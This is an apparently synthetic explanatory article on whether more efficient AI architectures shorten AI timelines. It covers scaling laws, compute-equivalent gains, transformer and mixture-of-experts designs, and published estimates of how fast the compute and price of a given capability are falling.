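# Do faster, cheaper AI architectures shorten AI timelines, and do they favour haste or caution?

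## What makes an AI architecture faster or cheaper?

Most current AI systems, including chatbots and coding agents, run on neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in these chains, called parameters, get their values from training on data. A network's architecture determines which numbers it combines with which, and in what order. Two architectures can learn from the same text and reach the same skill with very different amounts of computation. Over the past decade or so, researchers have found designs that need less computation. Together with better data and training methods, these designs have cut the computation needed for a fixed level of capability by several times a year, on most estimates. This combined effect is usually called software progress, though many papers call it algorithmic progress.

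Software progress matters for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level, such as doing all AI research without people. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, wrote in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that if software progress is very fast, leading developers could build artificial general intelligence with much less computation than today's methods would need, and perhaps much sooner. The size of the effect is uncertain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

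People who agree that faster, cheaper architectures shorten AI timelines still disagree about whether to welcome this. Some want to build faster because they think powerful AI could advance medicine and science, and that waiting delays those benefits. Others want more time because they think nobody can yet reliably test or control such systems, and that every speed-up leaves fewer years to learn how. Governments face a similar choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

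### Compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to set a model's parameters, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model uses when it runs.

For language models, rough values of both follow from two numbers: the parameter count N and the number of tokens D in the training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To process one token the network multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, so running the model costs about 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward one. That makes 6N per token, and for a whole training run

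C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this accounting in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to establish the first well-known scaling laws for language models. A scaling law is an empirical formula that links a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. They measured performance by the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. They found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, but the improvement is smooth and predictable.

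A developer must also decide how to divide the compute between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size: given ten times the compute, make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models and fitting the formula

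L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The fit implied that N and D should grow at about the same rate. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 tokens per parameter), while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. Both models are transformers, so almost none of this efficiency gain came from architecture.

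### How researchers express a gain

Because more compute reliably improves performance, researchers can measure other improvements by the compute needed to match them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this measure the compute-equivalent gain. If a model with the improvement uses training compute C, and the old method would need an estimated C′ to reach the same performance, the gain is C′/C.

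Suppose an old design needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new design needs 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to reach the same loss. The new design's compute-equivalent gain is 4. If a lab switches to the new design and still uses 10²⁴ FLOP, its effective compute is its physical training compute multiplied by the gain, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its model should match one trained on the old design with four times the compute. If the lab also doubles its physical compute and the gain holds, effective compute rises to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

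The efficiency gain from a new architecture may well change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If loss falls more steeply with compute under the new design, the same innovation might give a 4× gain at 10²⁴ FLOP and a 10× gain at 10²⁶. In that case, a single multiplier means little without the scale at which it was measured.

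The gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra training tends to help with many tasks, while a technique such as calculator use helps with only a few.

### What each architecture computes

Before 2017, the leading networks for language were recurrent, and the best known was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-size list of numbers called its state. At each step, learned gates control how much of the old state is kept and how much of the new token is added. The work per token stays constant however long the text is. But each step must wait for the previous one to finish, so training leaves much of a chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic unused.

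*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removed the recurrence. The transformer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. An attention layer compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the matches into weights and takes the weighted sum of the values. A feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so all these comparisons can run at once.

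Whether attention takes less arithmetic than recurrence depends on the length of the text. For a text of n tokens and a network of width d (the length of the vector that represents each token), an attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². With a width of 1,000, attention needs half as many operations as recurrence for a text of 500 tokens, but a hundred times as many for 100,000 tokens. Machine translation usually handles single sentences, which are short enough to favour attention. On English to German, the smaller of the two transformers that Vaswani and colleagues trained scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for training. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, had scored 26.4 using 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 23 times as much. On English to French, the small transformer trailed the earlier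 systems and only the larger one beat them.

About two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer are in the feed-forward layers, and a "dense" transformer uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts transformer splits a feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only a few. The parameter count can then grow while the operations per token stay the same. However, the hardware has to hold all the experts in memory and move tokens between machines, and much of the efficiency is lost if the router overloads a few experts.

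Sparse attention reduces the n² term instead. By Kaplan and colleagues' operation count, attention takes as much computation as all the operations involving the parameters once the text is about 12 times as long as the network is wide. A standard transformer of width 7,168 reaches that point near 86,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes nearly 12 times as much computation as everything else. The model must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, known as the KV cache. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested one remedy, which is to compare each token only with its neighbours.

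DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described a more elaborate version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some layers compress the cache by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens, then compare each query only with a small selection of the merged entries and with the most recent tokens. Other layers compress the cache much more and compare each query with everything that remains. DeepSeek estimates that, at a length of one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs, even though it uses more parameters per token. The saving must be much smaller on short texts, where attention is a small part of the computation. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), 38 of the 40 layers still use a revised form of this design.

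State-space hybrids return to the LSTM's fixed-size state. A state-space layer such as Mamba-2 updates its state by a simpler, linear rule, which lets a chip process a whole training text in parallel. When the model runs, the computation and memory the layer needs per token do not grow with the length of the text. A fixed state cannot preserve every detail of a long document, so designers keep a few attention layers for exact look-up. NVIDIA's models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) consist mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers. NVIDIA reported that the smallest produced 3.3 times as much output per unit of time as a transformer of similar size, and in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) it claimed a factor of 5 over other leading open models at equal accuracy. Both figures come from the developer and measure the speed of running a model, so neither is a compute-equivalent gain in training.

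### The DeepSeek-V3 sum

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts transformer from December 2024, is a good case to work through because DeepSeek published the numbers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters. Nearly every layer contains one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others, of which the router selects eight. Only 37 billion parameters are therefore active for any one token, and the training text ran to 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters in place of N, the rule gives

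6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A dense model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed about 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same text, 18 times as much.

That factor of 18 overstates the benefit of the architecture, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would apply 18 times as much computation to each token and would almost certainly be better than DeepSeek-V3. The compute-equivalent gain holds quality fixed, so it compares DeepSeek-V3 with a dense model that only matches it, which would have far fewer than 671 billion parameters. If, for illustration, a dense model with 111 billion parameters did as well on the same tokens, the gain would be 111/37, or 3. Published estimates do fall well below the parameter ratio. For example, *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a gain of just over 7 for a model with about 32 times as many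 total as active parameters.

DeepSeek compared V3, before its final tuning, with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta that uses 11 times as many parameters per token. V3 scored higher on most benchmarks, including a set of competition mathematics problems (61.6 against 49.0), but Llama was very slightly better at predicting varied text. Which model counts as "equal" therefore depends on the test. The models also differ in training data and many other choices, so the scores do not isolate the contribution of the experts.

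The total in FLOP also leaves out some of the cost. DeepSeek put the training run at 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. That figure excludes the earlier research and trial runs that led to the design.

### Cheaper for whom?

So far "cheaper" has mostly meant that training a model of a given quality takes fewer operations. The compute-equivalent gain measures this reduction, which most directly affects when a leading lab can afford a new level of capability.

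A model can be cheaper to run without being cheaper to train. Chinchilla took as much compute to train as Gopher, but it has a quarter of the parameters, so it needs about a quarter of the compute per token. Developers often go further and train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they accept an inefficient training run in return for a model that costs little to use. Architecture can also make a model cheaper to run. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed vector instead of full keys and values, which comes to 576 numbers per token in each layer, where ordinary attention of the same dimensions would store 32,768.

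Techniques that save training compute can also increase the compute needed to use a model. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, the model produces 100 candidate solutions and a second model chooses among them. On a mathematics benchmark, this improved performance as much as increasing the training compute more than 26 times. It required a one-off addition of about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer then took 200 times as much compute as before.

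Finally, a capability can become cheaper to reproduce once one developer has achieved it. Published methods are free to copy, and a developer can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from one such method at about 10, using about 2.5% of the training compute. Ho of Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. These figures exclude the compute used to train the stronger model. Distillation can therefore spread a capability much more widely soon after it first appears, but it doesn't reduce costs for the developer that first trains a model with that capability.

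## How fast is the cost of a given AI capability falling?

On most estimates, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 20 each year. The figure depends a good deal on whether it includes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Distillation and copied methods speed up catch-up progress, and researchers can observe it fairly directly. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires knowing how much compute older methods, such as those of 2020, would need to match today's best system, and nobody has scaled them up that far.

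### Two ways to estimate the rate

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a level of capability, lists the models that reached it in order of release date, and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The slope of a straight line fitted to these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly rate. On a base-10 scale, a drop of 1 per year means the compute needed falls tenfold each year.

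Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He compared estimates of training compute for models released between 2023 and 2025 with their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For an index score of 20, the compute requirement falls 8.6-fold a year along a line that starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and passes through eight record-setting models. Other scores gave slopes from about 2× to almost 30,000× a year. The median was 16×. Scher weighted the slopes by judgement and got an average of about 60× a year, which would halve the compute requirement every two months.

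The other method is to write down a formula that links capability to compute and software, and fit it to many models at once. A simple version is

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b,

where k is the number of points that ten times more compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the old software would have needed 10^(Δb/k) times as much compute to deliver the same improvement. Suppose scores at fixed compute rise by 8 points a year. If k is 10, software progress is 10^0.8, or about 6× a year. If k is really 5, it is 10^1.6, or about 40×. A modest error in k therefore does a lot of damage.

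This is a real problem for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated progress at about 6× a year. They estimated k from models within the same family, which differ mainly in compute, and then used it to calculate b for the other models. Only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families, were suitable for estimating k. The central estimate of progress rose to 20× a year with a simpler regression, and to 10× when the team fitted lines to the record-setting models instead.

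The best-known older estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. They fitted dozens of statistical models to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by how well each language model predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a fall of about 2.8× a year, usually rounded to 3×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated 3× a year with a statistical model, but their data include some of the gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers tune the model for particular skills and behaviour.

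Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected these results in 2026 and added his own best guess.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Fall in compute per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Mainly statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, main result | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
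| Same paper, simpler regression | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same paper, direct observation | Mostly pre-training | Line through record-setters | 10× | Individual results from 2× to 400× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Scher at MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | Line through record-setters | 16× to 60× | Overall guess of 20×, with 2× to 200× (80%) |
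| Ho at Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including post-training | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The interval in the first row is much wider than the one in the original paper because Ho's table uses a later calculation on updated data. The last row is a judgement that Ho says might change from one day to the next. It is higher than the 2024 figure mainly because newer estimates are higher and because it is meant to include post-training.

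As a rough check, Ho compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute but does far worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho converted the difference into compute and got a rate of 2× to 5× a year. Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba suggest a faster rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. If that pace held for a year, the training compute needed would fall about 40×. But this comparison involves a single developer, and the later model was trained to reason at length, which matters for the cost of using it.

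### Why the estimates could be wrong

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few models to compare over long periods. The methods also introduce errors.

One of Ho's own papers treated software quality as a function of the date alone, as if every lab had equally good software at any given time. This is clearly false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting error could go in either direction. If the labs with the most compute also have the best software, the formula attributes some of the software's gains to compute and underestimates software progress. If labs with poor software use extra compute to make up for it, the formula gives too low a value for k and overestimates software progress. With Whitfill's correction, the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate,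 and Ho calls this potentially quite a devastating rebuttal.

Lines through record-setters don't need that assumption, but a few unusual models can distort them. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, the yearly rate would be 5¹², or more than 200 million. That is implausible as a measure of software progress, and Grok 4 was probably an inefficient starting point. The method also tends to pick up errors, because a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to become a record-setter. An early version of Scher's analysis gave around 200× a year because of a couple of such errors.

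One critic thought that two models drove Scher's published result: Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers many people think used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. The critic conceded the point but still thought the method unreliable because the slopes differed so much. The two nevertheless made similar forecasts of how much less compute a developer would need to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold. Someone who distrusts the 60× figure can therefore still think that catch-up progress is well above 3×.

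Post-training complicates every estimate in the table. The 2024 estimate left out both its compute and its benefits, so it probably understates total progress. Most later studies include some of the benefits but not the compute, which tends to overstate progress. Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of his models, in which case the omission would hardly matter, though he names Grok 4 as an exception. The balance may be different for newer models. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, get much of their skill from post-training. They also use more compute for each answer, which moves part of the cost to the user. Ho reports a one-off gain of roughly 10× in training efficiency from the early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests, but there is too little public data to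 estimate a yearly trend.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate software progress. Developers can train specifically for well-known tests, and test questions can leak into training data. Either would make newer models look better than they are. Ho thinks the correction needed is small, because some of the gains carry over to other tasks, but he has no precise figure for it.

These objections rule out confidence in any particular number, but they do less to weaken the looser claim that compute requirements fall by a factor of several each year. Methods with different weaknesses all give rates in that range, and some of the errors make the estimates too low. The very high figures are much weaker evidence about frontier progress, because they come from catching up to capabilities that already exist.

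### Shared methods and "secret sauce"

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and the other studies above mostly measure how fast the field as a whole is improving. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) also examined how much a model's performance depends on who trains it. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used a regression to explain each score by the model's training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the rest to the individual model. Each developer has its own term in the regression, so they didn't have to assume that all labs have equally good software.

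Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as using 7.5 times more compute. This is about 3.5× a year if spread evenly over the roughly 20 months between the middles of the first and last periods, close to the 2024 estimate. But the regression gives almost the same value for the middle period as for the last one, so all of the measured shared gain had arrived by the middle period. The result also changes with the sample. The regression coefficients imply a shared gain of about 2× when only the 122 models from major developers are included, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain, and about 50× for the larger half of those models. A yearly rate from this data is therefore no more reliable than the other estimates.

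The differences between developers are larger than the shared gain. Microsoft's models performed as if they had about 61 times as much compute as models from small developers, while the figure for DeepSeek was only 2.3. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from synthetic training text, which its small Phi models use heavily. Like distillation, training on synthetic text can leave out of the count the compute used to build a stronger model. Even within one developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. That gap may reflect specialisation and luck as much as transferable know-how.

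At the frontier, these advantages mattered much less. The best model in the first period was Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% after a correction for guessing. In the last period it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and had used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. The extra compute alone could explain the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 was rather inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had similarly attributed 60% to 95% of performance gains in the years before 2023 to more compute and data.

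Modest capabilities, by contrast, came to need much less compute. Among major developers, the compute used by the smallest model to score at least 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and developer-specific methods contributing about equally. When small developers were included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. So better software mostly let developers achieve existing capabilities with smaller models.

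The frontier result may not fully apply to today's systems, for two reasons. First, GPT-4.5's compute figure is an outside estimate, although compute remained the main driver when the researchers dropped all models whose figures came from that source. Second, and more importantly, the study leaves out reasoning models, and the researchers report that including ten of them makes frontier progress less dependent on scale. Ho of Epoch AI also observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if compute accounts for nearly all progress. He suspects better data was responsible.

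### The price of using a model

Most people pay only to use a finished model. Developers charge by the token, so a task costs the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-72B and cost about the same per token, but it was more expensive to use because its answers used many more tokens.

The price per token for a fixed level of quality has fallen steeply. A model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That is a fall of about 19× a year. The rate depends on the level of quality and the test used to measure it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes the falls between 2023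 and 2025 as rapid but unequal across tasks, and the underlying study found rates from 9× to 900× a year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which takes account of the number of tokens used. The price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by 5× to 10× a year. Some of this fall had nothing to do with software, because competition can force developers to accept smaller profits and chips get cheaper. To remove these effects, the paper used only open models, which any company can host and sell, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall of about 3× a year is probably the best available estimate of how much software alone cuts the cost of running a model, and it is well below the headline figures.

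Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI reported a faster fall in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). They tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five mathematics, science and puzzle-game benchmarks since 2023. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Pplware, a Portuguese technology site, describes their most striking example in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, at a cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, 725 times less. By comparison, the cost of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025.

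Emberson and Roodman also found that prices fall fastest when a capability is new. On average, the price of reaching a score fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first achieved it and by 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to about 75× and 5× a year. This may be because the first developer to offer a capability can charge a premium until rivals catch up, though they did not test this. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin, and the cost of producing an answer falls more slowly than its price. As Pplware notes, the results also assume a customer who always switches to the cheapest model, and few real customers do. Emberson and Roodman warn against treating the numbers as exact, because they have only three years of data and several defensible ways to average them.

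*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate. It finds that the price of a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu wanted a price index like those statistical agencies use, covering the whole market rather than only the cheapest models, and based the estimate on 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. An index that follows individual models falls by only 7% a year, because developers rarely change the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

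The 1.7× and 13× estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest option at each capability level, while Zhu's main index gives equal weight to every listing, including many that no careful buyer would choose. The estimates also cover different periods. Half of the fall in Zhu's index happened in just two months, February and September 2025, when the data first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. But these differences can't explain the whole gap. When Zhu followed only the cheapest models above a capability threshold, the price per token fell by 37% to 57% a year, depending on the threshold, which is still far slower than 13×.

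Some of the remaining difference may come from the capability scale. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks that hold the scale together had leaked into training data. Dropping those six barely changed the models' ranking, but it changed the gaps between their scores, and the estimated fall in price slowed to between 29% and 32% a year. The compute estimates may have the same problem, since they also depend on the gaps between models' scores.

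Most buyers would learn more from the price of a completed task than from the price of a token. Zhu's first version included a result on task prices, but the November 2026 revision withdraws it. Zhu had to apply token counts from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026 to every earlier month, and the data cannot show whether task prices rose or fell. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's record prices, so they neither support nor refute the 13× figure.

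Hardware improvements also make it harder to infer software progress from prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. Newer chips have more memory and faster connections, which can make a model cheaper to run even if the model and the number of operations stay the same.

### Why the frontier keeps getting more expensive

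Meanwhile, the leading labs' spending has risen. The cost of training a frontier language model has grown about 3.5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

These trends are compatible because the price estimates hold capability fixed, while the leading labs keep training more capable models. Suppose a leading model costs $100 million to train, and better software cuts the cost of matching it tenfold within a year. A rival can then match it for $10 million, but the leading lab has little reason to train the same model again. If it instead spends $350 million on a new model, it gets 3.5 times the compute and 10 times the efficiency, or 35 times the effective compute.

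The cost of using models follows a similar pattern. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI pointed out that reasoning models keep improving on many tasks as users let them think for longer. The best available result therefore tends to be expensive, even as last year's best result becomes cheap to match. This is a particular problem when testing new models for dangerous capabilities, because a test on a small budget may miss what a model can do on a large one.

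AI's cost per task can rise without making it worse value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributed the rise in cost per task to models completing longer tasks, which would also take a person more time. It estimated that using the models cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge for the same work.

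## How much of the gain comes from new architectures?

Most estimates of the yearly rate of software progress combine gains from architecture, training methods and data. Attempts to separate them suggest that the transformer was by far the biggest architectural gain since 2012 and that later changes to it have been much smaller. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress since then came from data. Most of the experiments use models thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, which matters because some gains grow with scale.

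### Swapping out the parts of a transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions could explain a total efficiency gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, a figure from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They took a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

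Most components made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from normalising the numbers that enter each layer instead of those that leave it, which makes training more stable. AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters, gave 1.67× over the older SGD. Rotary position encoding, a way to represent each token's place in the text, gave 1.44×, and SwiGLU, a newer function inside the feed-forward layers, gave 1.17×. The schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training changed the result by less than 5%.

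Multiplying these gains overstates their joint effect. Between an LSTM and the modern transformer, the individual gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured difference was 7.9×. For the changes since 2017 alone, the product was 3.55× and the measured gain 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a design work best together, so an old component does worse in a new model than it did in its original one. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the 7.9× and 1.33× come from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs gave 5.9× and 2.7×.

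*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reported a similarly modest gain for a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about 3.5× from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention on a chip) together.

Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts (2×), better data (3×) and better ways to split text into tokens (1.6×). This brought their total at this small scale to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

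### Gains that grow with scale

Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. To test this, they trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each design they fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α).

Here 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even an ideal model would have, and α determines how steeply the rest of the loss falls. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components and 0.067 for the LSTM.

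The exponents determine how the gain changes with scale. If f(C) is the gain over an old method that uses compute C, setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α_old/α_new),

where k is a constant. When the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. Between the LSTM and the modern transformer, the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so a hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6. On the fitted curves, the gain rises from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4. Between the 2017-style and modern transformers, the power is only about 0.04, and the same hundredfold increase multiplies the gain by just 1.2.

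The other scale-dependent change is the "Chinchilla correction", in which Hoffmann and colleagues revised Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. This is not a change in architecture. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect instead of measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for the loss is right and worked out how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule. The waste is small near the scales that Kaplan tested and grows beyond them. The true saving depends on which rule developers followed, and for many models nobody outside the lab knows which one that was.

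Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute their trend gives for a notable model in 2023. The gains multiply, so the shares in the last column are calculated with logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including 2× for mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
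| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the log gain. The total gain is about 2.1× a year, which is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× it was meant to explain over the whole period. Commentaries that quote a total above 20,000× rely on an earlier version of the paper. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period may be only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years. If that is right, developers with the most compute gained far more from better algorithms than small developers did.

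Scale dependence also makes a yearly rate hard to interpret. If a lab trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with about four times more compute, its efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, because the LSTM would need a growing multiple of the transformer's compute to match it. The gain over a dense transformer would stay at 2× on Gundlach and colleagues' assumptions, a growth rate of zero. A researcher who uses an old baseline can therefore measure exponential progress even when the architecture hasn't changed.

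Small experiments can miss these gains. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a memory-saving design from 2019. Researchers first tried it mainly on small models, which had plenty of memory, and its value became clear only when models grew.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Ho of Epoch AI made this objection to an earlier version of the paper, and it still applies. He added that scale dependence might change with scale. A trend that closely follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot for small models can still bend at larger scales.

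Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the scaling exponents by widening and narrowing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed only the exponent and left the rest of the formula alone, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, although this method also changes the losses within the range they had measured. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain. The claim that a few changes dominate is much better supported than the figure of 3,360×.

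But even that claim depends on a fair test of the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might give the LSTM a steeper curve and shrink the gap. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, so they could not measure gains from handling long documents, which matter a lot for today's models.

### Architecture, data or engineering?

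In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) combines these results with other evidence to estimate algorithmic progress since 2018. He divides it into five kinds: better learning algorithms, methods that make long texts practical, engineering for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reasoning training that a single efficiency number doesn't capture. He thinks learning algorithms have gained less than 10× since 2018, not counting the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. His rough breakdown is 2× to 3× from mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× from the other components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× from tricks they left out. Byrnes stresses that he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

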